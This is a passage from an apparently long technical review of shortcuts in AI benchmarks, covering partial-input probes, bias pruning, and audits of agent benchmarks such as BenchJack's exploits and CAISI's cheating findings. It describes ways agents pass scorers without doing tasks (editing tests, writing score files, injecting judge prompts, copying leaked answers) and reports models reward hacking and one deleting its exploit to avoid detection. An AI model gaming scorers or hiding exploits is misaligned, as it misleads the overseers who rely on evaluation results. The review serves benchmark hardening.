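The stress test also gives each question a score, and Brown and colleagues use these scores in a procedure called Iterative Bias Pruning. It removes a batch of the questions that the probe answers best, runs the probe again on the rest, and repeats this until it has removed a set number or no remaining question scores above a threshold. The loop is the same as AFLite's, except that the probe sees only part of the input.

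Removing the questions the probe answers best is bound to lower its average score, so a lower average doesn't show that the benchmark has improved. A better measure is how much the video raises another model's score. This can also change by chance or because the benchmark is smaller, so Brown and colleagues compare each pruned version with versions from which they removed the same number of questions at random.

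The next table shows the results for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, with scores in percent.

| Version of VSI-Bench | Questions removed | With video | Without video | Benefit of video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0% | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Automated pruning within each question type | 54% | – | – | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Random removal | 54% | – | – | 12.2 to 12.4 |
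| Automated pruning within each answer format | 19.5% | – | – | 12.4 |

Hand-written filters for each question type gave the best result, ahead of automated pruning. One filter used how close an object's size was to the average for that type of object. Automated pruning did better than random removal when it worked within question types, but it had almost no effect when it only separated multiple-choice from numerical questions.

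The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, including 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. The pruned benchmark therefore tests a different mix of skills, and Brown and colleagues released it as a separate benchmark rather than as a replacement.

The pruned version also still contains shortcuts. Fine-tuning raised LLaVA-Video-7B's score on it without the video from 20.3% to 32.0%, so patterns the model learned from the training questions still worked on this version. Brown and colleagues did not rerun the stress test on the pruned set, although they recommend doing so before any release.

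Pruning changed the benefit of video by between −0.5 and +2.2 points for the five other models that didn't have the highest original no-video scores. The benefit rose by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a spatial reasoning model that had also scored well without the video. Pruning has little effect on a model that hasn't learned the patterns, so a designer who tries it only on such models could wrongly conclude that the removed questions were harmless.

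On MMMU, where the stress test had found little, pruning 100 of 900 questions raised one model's benefit from seeing the images by 0.8 points, from 6.7 to 7.5. The new figure is well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 that random removal produced. This result fits the idea that MMMU has few learnable patterns, but it is a weak control because the same model's benefit also barely changed on the pruned VSI-Bench.

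Different probes also flag different questions. On VSI-Bench, the language model selected 200 questions for removal and the random forest selected 1,000. They shared 68, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from how the two rank questions, since only the language model's scores subtract those of an untrained model. But replacing Qwen2-7B with another language model also changed about 40% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions. The scores are better for choosing which questions to inspect than for deleting questions automatically.

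### Choosing the folds

The result of a stress test depends on how the designer divides the questions into folds. VSI-Bench asks several questions about each room, so random folds often put questions about the same room in both training and test folds. The probe can then answer test questions using facts about the room that it learned in training. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a room in one fold, the random forest's score fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, and most of the drop came from questions about the order in which objects appear. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what it had learned applied to new rooms.

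Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, studied AgentDojo-Traj, a dataset for testing guards, which are models that approve or block an agent's actions. It contains 1,220 steps, each labelled safe or unsafe, from four domains. They built a lookup table that gives each step the most common label for its tool and uses no other information about the step. If the tool isn't in the table, the step gets the most common label overall.

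They measured the lookup's success with the F1 score. If precision is the share of flagged steps that are really unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe steps that the lookup flags, then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The lookup scored 0.901 with folds that mixed the domains but kept the steps of each interaction together. It scored 0.495 when Demirkiran and Ernstberger trained it on three domains and tested it on the fourth. Flagging every step as unsafe would score 0.448, because 352 of the 1,220 steps are unsafe. The lookup failed on new domains because only 17.3% of the steps use a tool that also appears in another domain.

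Both figures are useful, but for different situations. If a developer trains a guard on steps from the same four domains, the guard could reach a high score by learning which tools usually appear in unsafe steps. If the benchmark is meant to measure how well guards handle new domains, and its test does use new ones, this shortcut helps little. A designer should therefore hold out whatever will be new when people use the benchmark. The designer should also report results for random folds, because held-out tasks of the same kind can share benchmark-wide shortcuts.

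The baseline should be chosen as carefully as the folds. On a related dataset, AgentHarm-Traj, flagging every step as unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.836, because 525 of its 731 steps are unsafe. Averaging the rule's accuracy on safe steps with its accuracy on unsafe steps gives only 50%, which shows that it can't distinguish them.

Some features that predict the label are also relevant to the task. In AgentDojo-Traj, a tag that marks text from an outside source appears in the records of all 352 unsafe steps and 321 of the 868 safe ones. Flagging every step that has the tag as unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.687. But text from outside warrants more caution, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger don't assume that a guard's use of the tag is a shortcut.

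### Why a high probe score doesn't show that models use the pattern

Demirkiran and Ernstberger distinguish between a cue that predicts the labels and a cue that a system uses. A partial-input probe can show only that the cue predicts the labels, because the probe is a different model that had no other way to answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) draws the same distinction for models that judge where an agent went wrong. The paper moves one cue within the record of a failure, leaving the error where it was, to test whether the model uses that cue.

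In early work on SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into "easy" items, which a classifier that saw only the hypothesis had labelled correctly, and "hard" items, which it had not. One of the best models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and the researchers concluded that such models relied heavily on clues in the hypothesis. But the easy items might also be easier for a model that reads both sentences properly, so the gap alone doesn't show that the models relied on those clues.

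Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They took items that a simple model had solved, mostly from clues of this kind, and edited the context to change the correct label, leaving the sentence with the clues unchanged. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, and the edited one puts her in the Sahara, so the label changes from contradiction to entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

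Srikanth and Rudinger edited 300 SNLI items and 300 from a related task. A RoBERTa model trained on the original data, with all its clues, still got about 73% of the edited SNLI items right, so it was clearly using the premise. But it had scored 91% on the ordinary test set, and its accuracy was only 42% on neutral items that the researchers had turned into entailments. The claim in the paper's title that models don't ignore context is therefore too strong, although some of the drop may come from the edited items being harder. The paper describes partial-input results as "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the context but not that it is.

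In a larger study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found that the results depend on the dataset. They replaced part of each input with the corresponding part of another item chosen at random, then measured how often the model's answer changed. For example, if a model first says that a premise entails a hypothesis, its answer should change to neutral when the premise is replaced with an unrelated one.

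On SQuAD2.0, a set of reading questions, fine-tuned models changed their answers in 97.6% to 99.5% of cases, although models that saw only part of the input also did very well on it. On MultiNLI, when the premise no longer had anything to do with the hypothesis, models changed their answers in 46.9% to 81.8% of cases. The model that did so least often kept its answer more than half the time.

Making these swaps takes little work because a program can do it, but a model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would pass easily. The sentences in each new pair also have to be unrelated, which Elazar and colleagues checked by hand. They left out SNLI because only 70% of its random pairs were neutral. Many of its captions describe a man or a woman doing something, so two random captions are often related.

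Whether a model uses a pattern can also change with very little training, or none. GPT-3 changed its answers on 92.9% of the MultiNLI swaps when its prompt had no worked examples, but on only 62.0% when it had three examples of each label, even though its accuracy on the ordinary test improved. Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs labelled neutral to T5-large's training data, and the model then changed its answers on 99.7% of the swaps, up from 71.5%. Its accuracy on the ordinary test stayed at 89.3%, so the benchmark score did not show that the original version ignored the premise far more often.

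A designer looking for latent shortcuts therefore still has reason to act on a high probe score, even when current models read the whole question. The score shows that a model could learn the pattern, and the VSI-Bench experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to use it to answer.

### Why a low probe score doesn't clear a benchmark

A probe can also fail on a benchmark that is full of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding code words to SNLI. Each premise gets the word A, C or E, each hypothesis gets B, D or F, and the combination reveals the label.

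| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a probe given only the premise or only the hypothesis learns nothing from its code word. A model given both can use the two code words to get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

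Feng and colleagues found a weaker pattern of this kind in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%, and 74.6% when they also gave it the last noun of the premise. The gain amounts to solving 15% of the items it had got wrong. In one case, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The word doesn't contradict the hypothesis, but people in captions often smile at cameras, and the model had learned the association. An ordinary partial-input probe would have missed this because it never receives the hypothesis and the premise noun together.

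A stronger model may also find shortcuts that a weak probe misses. The wrong answers in SWAG, a multiple-choice test of commonsense, were chosen to fool a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model that read the full input, then solved the test easily. Brown and colleagues therefore treat their stress-test score as a lower bound on what a better probe could learn from the same text. Because their probe leaves out the image, it also can't detect visual shortcuts, such as a background that gives away the answer.

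Partial-input probes also can't detect a faulty scorer, because they count an answer as correct whenever the scorer does. For example, they can't reveal that a test suite accepts broken code or that an agent can change its own result.

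## Searching the scoring system for ways to pass without doing the task

To find faults in a scorer, an auditor has to look for ways to pass without the intended skill. Software security reviewers assume that anything an outsider can send to a program may be an attack, and an auditor can treat an agent's answers, files and commands the same way, even if current agents behave well.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also says in its *Background* on cheating in evaluations that scoring functions must resist subversion by the models they score. It defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, because an unintended solution makes the score misleading whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule.

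The auditor first maps what the agent can reach, then submits answers that contain no work, checks for each known class of flaw, builds a harmless demonstration exploit, and counts the tasks the exploit passes.

### Mapping what the agent can read, write and influence

The auditor lists everything the agent can read during an attempt, everything it can write or change, and everything the scorer reads to decide the result. If the scorer reads something the agent can write or change, the agent may be able to raise its score without doing better work.

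For SWE-bench, comparing these lists would reveal the flaw described earlier, that a submitted patch can influence the test results. It would also show that the existing defence is partial, because SWE-bench restores the known test files before scoring but leaves any other files the patch added.

The list of readable files can also reveal leaked answers. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a secret string, CAISI discovered that agents had found one of the strings in a configuration file, where somebody had included it by accident.

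### Submitting answers that contain no work

The easiest test is to replace the model with a program that returns nothing, the same text on every task, or random answers. Such a program should score close to zero, or close to chance if the questions are multiple-choice.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The scorer counts these tasks as passed if the agent leaves the bookings unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent running GPT-4o passed 35%. The impossible tasks are meant to test whether the agent recognises that the rules forbid the request, but unchanged bookings don't show whether it did.

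In another 2% of the airline tasks, the scorer only checks whether the reply contains certain text from the database. An agent that copied the whole database into its reply would pass those too. On WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites, a judging model accepted empty replies on tasks that have no answer.

Random answers show whether the correct answer is too easy to guess. CAISI found that all 14 models it reviewed on Cybench had tried to guess a secret string at least once, and none had succeeded. The random program should get as many tries as the harness allows. If one guess passes with probability *g*, then

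chance of passing within *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *g*)ᵏ

With a 1% chance per guess, 50 tries give about a 40% chance of passing.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a "null model", which gives the same response to every prompt, can score well on benchmarks that use a model as the judge. It achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, even though that benchmark adjusts for answer length. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The response was designed to mislead the judge, so an auditor who submitted only ordinary text could have missed the weakness.

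Newer advice for designers who use judges is to mark clearly where the answer begins and ends, remove text that looks like instructions, and require the verdict in a fixed format. The 2024 scores apply to the judges used at the time, so a designer has to repeat the test whenever the judge changes. Many agent benchmarks also score with tests or scripts, which have different weaknesses.

### Eight classes of flaw

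Wang and colleagues audited ten agent benchmarks with BenchJack, a program that guides a coding agent through the search for shortcuts. They first studied reported cases of reward hacking and grouped the causes into eight classes.

| Class | Design error | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs the patch and the tests in one container |
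| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena, a test of network management, has 5,000 questions and answers in a public repository |
| Remote code execution | The scorer runs text from the agent as a program | AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, does this with some answers to database questions |
| Prompt injection | A judging model can mistake the agent's answer for instructions | WebArena doesn't mark where the answer begins and ends in the judge's prompt |
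| Weak string matching | The scorer accepts any answer that contains the right text | On some WebArena tasks, a long list of possible answers passes |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring code skips a check or lets an error through | MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, doesn't treat an error during scoring as a failure |
| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer relies on results that the agent could have changed | FrontierSWE, a set of very long programming tasks, reads the score from a file the agent can write |
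| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | AgentBench's database environment has control over other containers on the host machine |

The classes overlap. For example, when an agent and a scorer share an environment, the scorer often also relies on output that the agent can change. Wang and colleagues sometimes put an exploit in one class in their overview and another in their detailed account, so their totals for each class are only approximate.

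Flaws that are harmless on their own can also become serious in combination. Excessive permissions rarely let an agent pass a task, but on AgentBench they would have let an agent that exploited the code execution flaw take over the host machine.

### The checklists

Wang and colleagues turned the classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no items in seven categories.

| Category | Items | One thing to check |
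| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation | 6 | Scoring code runs outside the agent's environment |
| Input handling | 4 | The scorer never runs the agent's text as code |
| Judging models | 5 | Clear markers separate the answer from the judge's instructions |
| Scoring | 5 | Failed and crashed tasks still count in the total |
| Evaluation logic | 3 | An empty answer scores zero on every task |
| Permissions | 5 | The agent can reach only the internet addresses it needs |
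| Adversarial testing | 2 | Someone tries to subvert the complete evaluation before release |

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, covers more than security. It starts from two conditions:

- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the intended skill.
- **Outcome validity:** the scorer reports a pass if and only if the agent has completed the task.

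Task validity fails when a task can be done without the skill it is meant to test, or can't be done even with that skill. Outcome validity fails when the scorer accepts a failure or rejects a success. The checklist has 10 items on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on how designers report results and limitations.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten agent benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming tasks, an agent could replace the tests and score 100% without completing any task. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post by Daniel Kang, one of the checklist's developers, describes a simpler error in WebArena, where the scorer accepted "45 + 8 minutes" when the correct answer was 63 minutes.

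The checklist also covers errors that lower scores. In OSWorld, a benchmark for desktop computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

One item on the checklist is to look for odd results in a trial run. If agents fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they pass only the hard ones, they may be using a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues noticed such a result on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. Agents consistently passed one type of attack because they could reach a server by a route the designers hadn't intended. Closing the route lowered success rates by 10%. For another type of attack, the scorer searched a log for a particular command without checking that it had run, which inflated scores by 32.5%.

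*Automating ML for Science* (2026) shows how designers can use the checklist while building an evaluation. A trial run exposed shortcuts, so the final design keeps the test set away from the agent trying to improve its score. A separate agent calculates the score with standard code, and another inspects the record of each attempt.

### Building a harmless demonstration

Going through a checklist by hand takes time, and a new version of the benchmark needs another review. It can also be hard to judge from the code alone whether a flaw would change the score. BenchJack automates much of the review and tests its conclusions by building an exploit. It works in three stages:

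1. **Reconnaissance.** BenchJack finds the official way to run the benchmark, the scoring code, the task files and the places where the agent's data reaches the scorer. It also lists every task.
2. **Flaw scan.** It checks for all eight classes and records the evidence, severity and affected tasks. Ordinary code-scanning tools help to find risky operations but are less useful for errors in logic.
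3. **Exploit construction.** It builds an attempt that should score as highly as possible without solving anything. It runs the attempt, studies the tasks that still fail, and tries to improve it.

A script with prepared responses usually takes the place of the tested model. If the script passes, a model could have earned the same result by giving the same responses. This comparison only works if the script follows the rules of an ordinary run:

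- It uses the official entry point and the normal agent harness.
- It changes nothing in the benchmark before the run starts.
- It uses only information and actions available to a tested model.
- It doesn't depend on the user setting up the benchmark incorrectly.

The demonstration should also change only the score. The AgentBench exploit did only that, although the same flaws would have allowed control of the host.

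Two of the ten demonstrations appear not to follow these rules strictly. On WebArena, the script also answered requests meant for the judging model, which a tested model normally can't do, so the exploit may pass fewer tasks in an ordinary run. On MLE-bench, the exploit downloaded public competition data, although BenchJack's own instructions forbid downloads. This is less of a problem because MLE-bench gives real agents internet access.

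Running every task can be expensive, so BenchJack can also test a sample. If an exploit passes all of 10 randomly chosen tasks, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would pass at least 74% of the benchmark, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Wang and colleagues ran every task for their published results.

### What BenchJack found

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws. The exploits confirm only the flaws they use, so some of the others could be false alarms.

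The table shows how many tasks each exploit passed. The last column shows how many tasks a new exploit passed after one round of repairs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Original exploit | New exploit after repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentBench | 903 | 300 (33%) | 135 (15%) |
| FrontierSWE | 17 | 17 (100%) | 17 (100%) |
| MLE-bench | 75 | 74 (99%) | 74 (99%) |
| NetArena | 5,030 | 5,000 (99%) | 3,487 (69%) |
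| OSWorld | 369 | 369 (100%) | 29 (8%) |
| SkillsBench | 88 | 79 (90%) | 79 (90%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 731 (100%) | 171 (23%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 500 (100%) | 400 (80%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 | 241 (100%) | 228 (95%) |
| WebArena | 812 | 812 (100%) | 52 (6%) |

Wang and colleagues describe the original results as near-perfect on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception is AgentBench, where the exploit worked only on the database tasks. The result on SkillsBench, which tests coding skills, was 90% because nine tasks failed for technical reasons. The Terminal-Bench figures are less certain because the overview lists only 89 tasks.

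Most of the 219 flaws affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Those that affect every task matter far more. The exploitable share counts each task once, however many flaws it has. If 40 tasks in a 500-task benchmark each have their own flaw, the exploitable share is 8%. If the shared scorer also has a flaw that works on every task, the share is 100%, and fixing all 40 local flaws would not lower it. Fixing the shared flaw alone would lower it to 8%.

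The number of flaws in each class is a poor guide to what to repair first. BenchJack found fewer isolation failures than logic gaps, but an isolation failure was more likely to affect every task. Isolation failures and misplaced trust in the agent's output each played a main part in four of the ten exploits.

### Repairing a benchmark and attacking it again

BenchJack can also work in a loop with a second coding agent, which receives the exploit and the list of flaws and edits the benchmark to block them. BenchJack then audits the edited version and tries to build a new exploit. The loop ends when BenchJack fails to build one, or when fixing the remaining flaws would require redesigning the benchmark.

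One round of repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but the new exploits still passed most tasks on six of the ten benchmarks, as the last column of the table shows. A designer who reran only the original exploits would have thought the repairs had worked.

Wang and colleagues ran the loop for three rounds on the other four benchmarks: AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-Bench Pro and WebArena. The exploitable share fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. They describe this as a fall from near 100%, which is true of three of the benchmarks, but AgentBench started at 33%.

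The exploits that remained after the first round relied on weaknesses like those in τ-bench. On OSWorld, all 29 remaining exploits came from tasks where the right answer is to report that the task is impossible, and the scorer still didn't require a reason. On WebArena, a long list of numbers and common words passed 52 tasks whose answers were very short.

An exploitable share of zero would be more convincing with evidence that correct solutions still pass, but Wang and colleagues report only the exploit rates. One of the OSWorld repairs gives a score of zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the agent's own machine, which blocks the exploit but also makes those tasks impossible to pass. A designer should run correct reference solutions before and after each repair, and count the tasks where the exploit now fails but the reference solution still passes.

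### Why a shared environment resists repair

Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of a repair's success was whether the agent could affect the process that produced the scorer's evidence. Repairs usually blocked the exploit they were written for if the agent had no access to that process, but if the agent and the scorer shared an environment, the next exploit often bypassed the repair.

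A scorer has to accept the evidence that doing the task would produce. An agent that can write any evidence it likes can produce the same evidence without doing the task. The scorer then receives identical input in both cases, so no check of that input can tell them apart.

Several repairs failed for this reason:

- On Terminal-Bench, a test of using a computer through text commands, a repair put secret markers around the test results to show that they came from the official test run. But the agent could still alter a program that produced the results between the markers.
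- On SkillsBench, a repair deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so the next exploit used larger ones.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a repair banned patches that changed certain files, so the next exploit used files that weren't on the list.

SWE-Bench Pro did better because its repaired version separated the agent from the scoring more thoroughly. It blocked the network, kept the agent from changing its inputs, and interpreted the test results outside the container. The new exploit still passed 23% of the tasks, all of them from Python projects. It passed 171 of the 266 Python tasks (64%) and none of the 465 in other languages.

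Programming benchmarks are especially hard to protect because the scorer has to run the agent's code. Running the tests in a new container removes anything the agent left in the old one, but the submitted code still runs during the tests. A safer design runs that code in a separate process and compares its outputs from outside. Some of the SkillsBench repairs did this, and the exploit that had passed those tasks then failed them.

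Separating the answers and scoring from the agent doesn't help if the answers are public. The repairs to MLE-bench removed the private answers from the agent's container and moved the scoring elsewhere. The new exploit still passed 74 of 75 competitions because it could recover the answers from the original public data. To prevent this, the designers would need data that nobody can match to a public source.

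Some of the failures may also be due to the experimental setup. On FrontierSWE, Wang and colleagues couldn't download the original environments and used nearly empty replacements. On several tasks, the scoring script stopped before it reached the repair. They say the exploit also worked where the repair did run, but the 100% figure would be more convincing if they had tested the complete environments.

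Hao Wang, who led the work, sees this as a design problem. He told Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, that traditional software projects had separate system design stages, which many agent benchmarks skip. The results of the repairs support his point, because separating the agent from the scorer is much easier before the rest of the benchmark depends on a shared environment.

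### Whether models would use the exploits

This kind of audit may find exploits that no model would use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown frontier models using BenchJack's exploits in normal runs, and that some may be hard for a model to devise. BenchJack could also study the scoring code beforehand, which many tested agents can't do. An exploitable share of 100% is therefore not evidence that published scores are false.

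Recorded rates of successful cheating can be low. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that in CAISI's past evaluations, at least 0.3% of attempts on Cybench succeeded through cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% succeeded by looking up newer code and 0.2% by exploiting the tests. The rate was much higher, at least 4.8%, on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where several models had found the same loopholes.

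Unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models in CAISI's review edited the tests on at least one task, and o4-mini did so on eight. None of these edits worked, because the designers had built the scorer to restore the test files before running them.

Models also seem to cheat more when they can see how the scorer works. Wang and colleagues cite METR's finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked the reward in more than 30% of evaluation runs. Buntz reports that the rate reached 100% on some tasks where the model could see the scoring function.

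The objection is reasonable when someone wants to know how far to trust an existing score, but weaker when a developer plans to train on the benchmark. In the earlier LeetCode experiment, the exploit rate before training was about as low as the rates CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified, but within 200 training steps the exploit had become the model's usual way to pass. An audit can identify exploits that the scorer would reward, though it can't predict whether training will produce a particular one.

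### What a failed search shows

A search may find nothing only because the auditor wasn't good enough. According to Buntz's report of April 2026, an earlier exploit agent from the same Berkeley group scored 73% on OSWorld. BenchJack later passed all 369 tasks. The first result would have underestimated how much of the benchmark was exploitable.

The value of a failed search depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the benchmark has a serious flaw, and let *d* be the chance that one search would find it. After *n* independent searches that find nothing, the probability that a flaw remains is

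*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*]

All ten benchmarks in the BenchJack audit were exploitable, so suppose that *p*, the probability that a benchmark has a flaw before any search, is 90%. If each search has a 50% chance of finding a flaw when there is one, the probability that one remains after three failed searches is still 53%. If each search has a 90% chance, that probability is about 1%.

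Three runs of BenchJack aren't three independent searches, because the same coding agent is likely to miss the same flaws each time. A different auditing agent or a human reviewer would add more information than another run. An auditor can estimate *d* by planting known flaws in copies of the benchmark and counting how many the search finds. The estimate will be too high if the planted flaws are easier to find than real ones.

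The eight classes are also based on past cases, and Wang and colleagues say they may not cover new kinds of evaluation. A design that makes a whole class of exploit impossible is therefore better evidence than a failed search. For instance, if the reference answers don't exist anywhere the agent can reach, it can't copy them, however skilled it is.

Reviewing transcripts after the benchmark is in use can reveal exploits that the audit missed. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which several language models read each transcript, along with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat that includes an "other" category for anything new. CAISI's staff checked the successful cases by hand, but the system can still miss some cheating.

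Such a review can find an exploit only after an agent has tried it. It also requires the full record of the agent's commands, because the files left at the end may not show the exploit. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of its Mythos Preview model running an exploit and then deleting it to avoid detection.

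## Estimating which shortcuts a model would learn

A developer who plans to train a model on a benchmark with a known shortcut needs to know whether the model is likely to find it, and how soon. The simplest way to estimate this is to sample the model many times before training and count how often it uses the shortcut. Counting is impractical when the model uses the shortcut very rarely, so researchers have looked for other ways to measure low rates and to predict how training will change them.

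### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 rollouts and finds no exploit. If the true exploit rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. For *n* clean rollouts, the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

A training run can contain a million rollouts. At a rate of 0.3%, about 3,000 of them would be exploits, even if training never made the exploit more common. To be equally confident that the run would contain fewer than one exploit on average, the auditor would need three million rollouts without an exploit, three times as many as in the run itself.

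The bound also assumes that the auditor recognises every exploit and samples the tasks in the same proportions as training will. An average over many tasks can hide one very exploitable task. If a model exploits one of 1,000 tasks in half its attempts and never exploits the others, its average exploit rate is 0.05%, and an auditor who samples one attempt per task has an even chance of missing the exploit.

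Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this unevenness to predict from a small test whether a model would misbehave on a much larger set of queries. For each test query, they estimate the probability *p* of the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each one. They extend this line to predict the highest probability in a larger set.

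Jones and colleagues used 900 queries about dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. An auditor could use the same method to estimate how exploitable the worst task in a large training set is. However, the method makes forecasts for a fixed model, and training changes the model.

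### Importance sampling with prefilled reasoning

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to estimate exploit rates too low to measure by counting exploits. It used its own testbed, djinn, which contains programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each problem has a vulnerable verifier that accepts one type of exploit and a secure verifier that accepts none. A solution counts as an exploit if it passes the vulnerable verifier and fails the secure one. The problem text includes a hint about the vulnerable verifier's flaw, written to look like part of a specification or an error log.

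In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to use exploits very slowly, if at all, during reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked them to. The group had planned to watch exploits emerge during this training, but switched to supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits.

The choice of model made a large difference here too. After fine-tuning on some of the exploit types, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B could both find about 35% of the other exploits when asked. Without being asked, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5%. Whether a model can find a shortcut on request may therefore be a poor predictor of how often it will use one.

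To estimate low rates, EleutherAI used importance sampling, a general method for studying rare events. It makes the event more common and then corrects for having done so. The models in this study reason in writing before they answer, so EleutherAI supplied the first few words of the reasoning, chosen to lead towards an exploit. This is called prefilling. The model then completed the reasoning and wrote a solution. For *m* attempts at one task,

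estimated exploit rate = (1/*m*) × Σ *E*ᵢ × *p*(*y*ᵢ)/*q*(*y*ᵢ)

Here *y*ᵢ is the opening supplied for attempt *i*, and *E*ᵢ is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 if it doesn't. The tested model would write the opening itself with probability *p*(*y*ᵢ), and the source of the openings would write it with probability *q*(*y*ᵢ). The estimate for an exploit type is the average over its tasks.

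Suppose 20 of 100 prefilled attempts end in an exploit, and the tested model is 10,000 times less likely than the source to write each opening. The estimated exploit rate is then 0.2/10,000, or 0.002%. At that rate, ordinary sampling would need about 150,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit.

The method works best with openings that often lead to exploits and that the tested model might plausibly write. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on examples of exploits that contained no reasoning, then took openings from the reasoning that this copy produced. Five-word openings from the copy led to exploits in 4.1% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The copy's openings were also typically about 400,000 times more probable under the tested model than Claude's.

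Even so, the early estimates were far too low. The table compares them with the exploit rates that EleutherAI measured by ordinary sampling as fine-tuning progressed.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

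At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were about two to five orders of magnitude too low. The formula is correct on average, but a few rare openings with very large weights can contribute most of that average, and a small sample usually misses them. When a sample includes some, the estimate can exceed 100%, as it did at checkpoint 76.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes the same weakness. If examples of a behaviour are hard to find, importance sampling will probably return an estimate of zero. The paper proposes estimating the probability from the model's internal activations instead. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this method can also be biased, because it treats parts of the activations as independent when they may not be. Both papers study the probability of a single token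 (a word or part of a word), which is much simpler than a complete exploit.

### Whether the trend predicts what a model learns

EleutherAI also tested whether a rise in the estimates could predict which types of exploit a model would learn. It counted a type as learned if the exploit rate exceeded 10% at any point in training. For each type, it fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used the slope as a score.

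The model learned the exploit in six of the 16 cases. EleutherAI measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen learned case has a higher score than a randomly chosen unlearned one. The AUC was 0.90 with checkpoints up to about step 5 and 1.00, a perfect separation, with checkpoints up to about step 14. With the openings written by Claude, it was 0.52 at the later cutoff, hardly better than chance.

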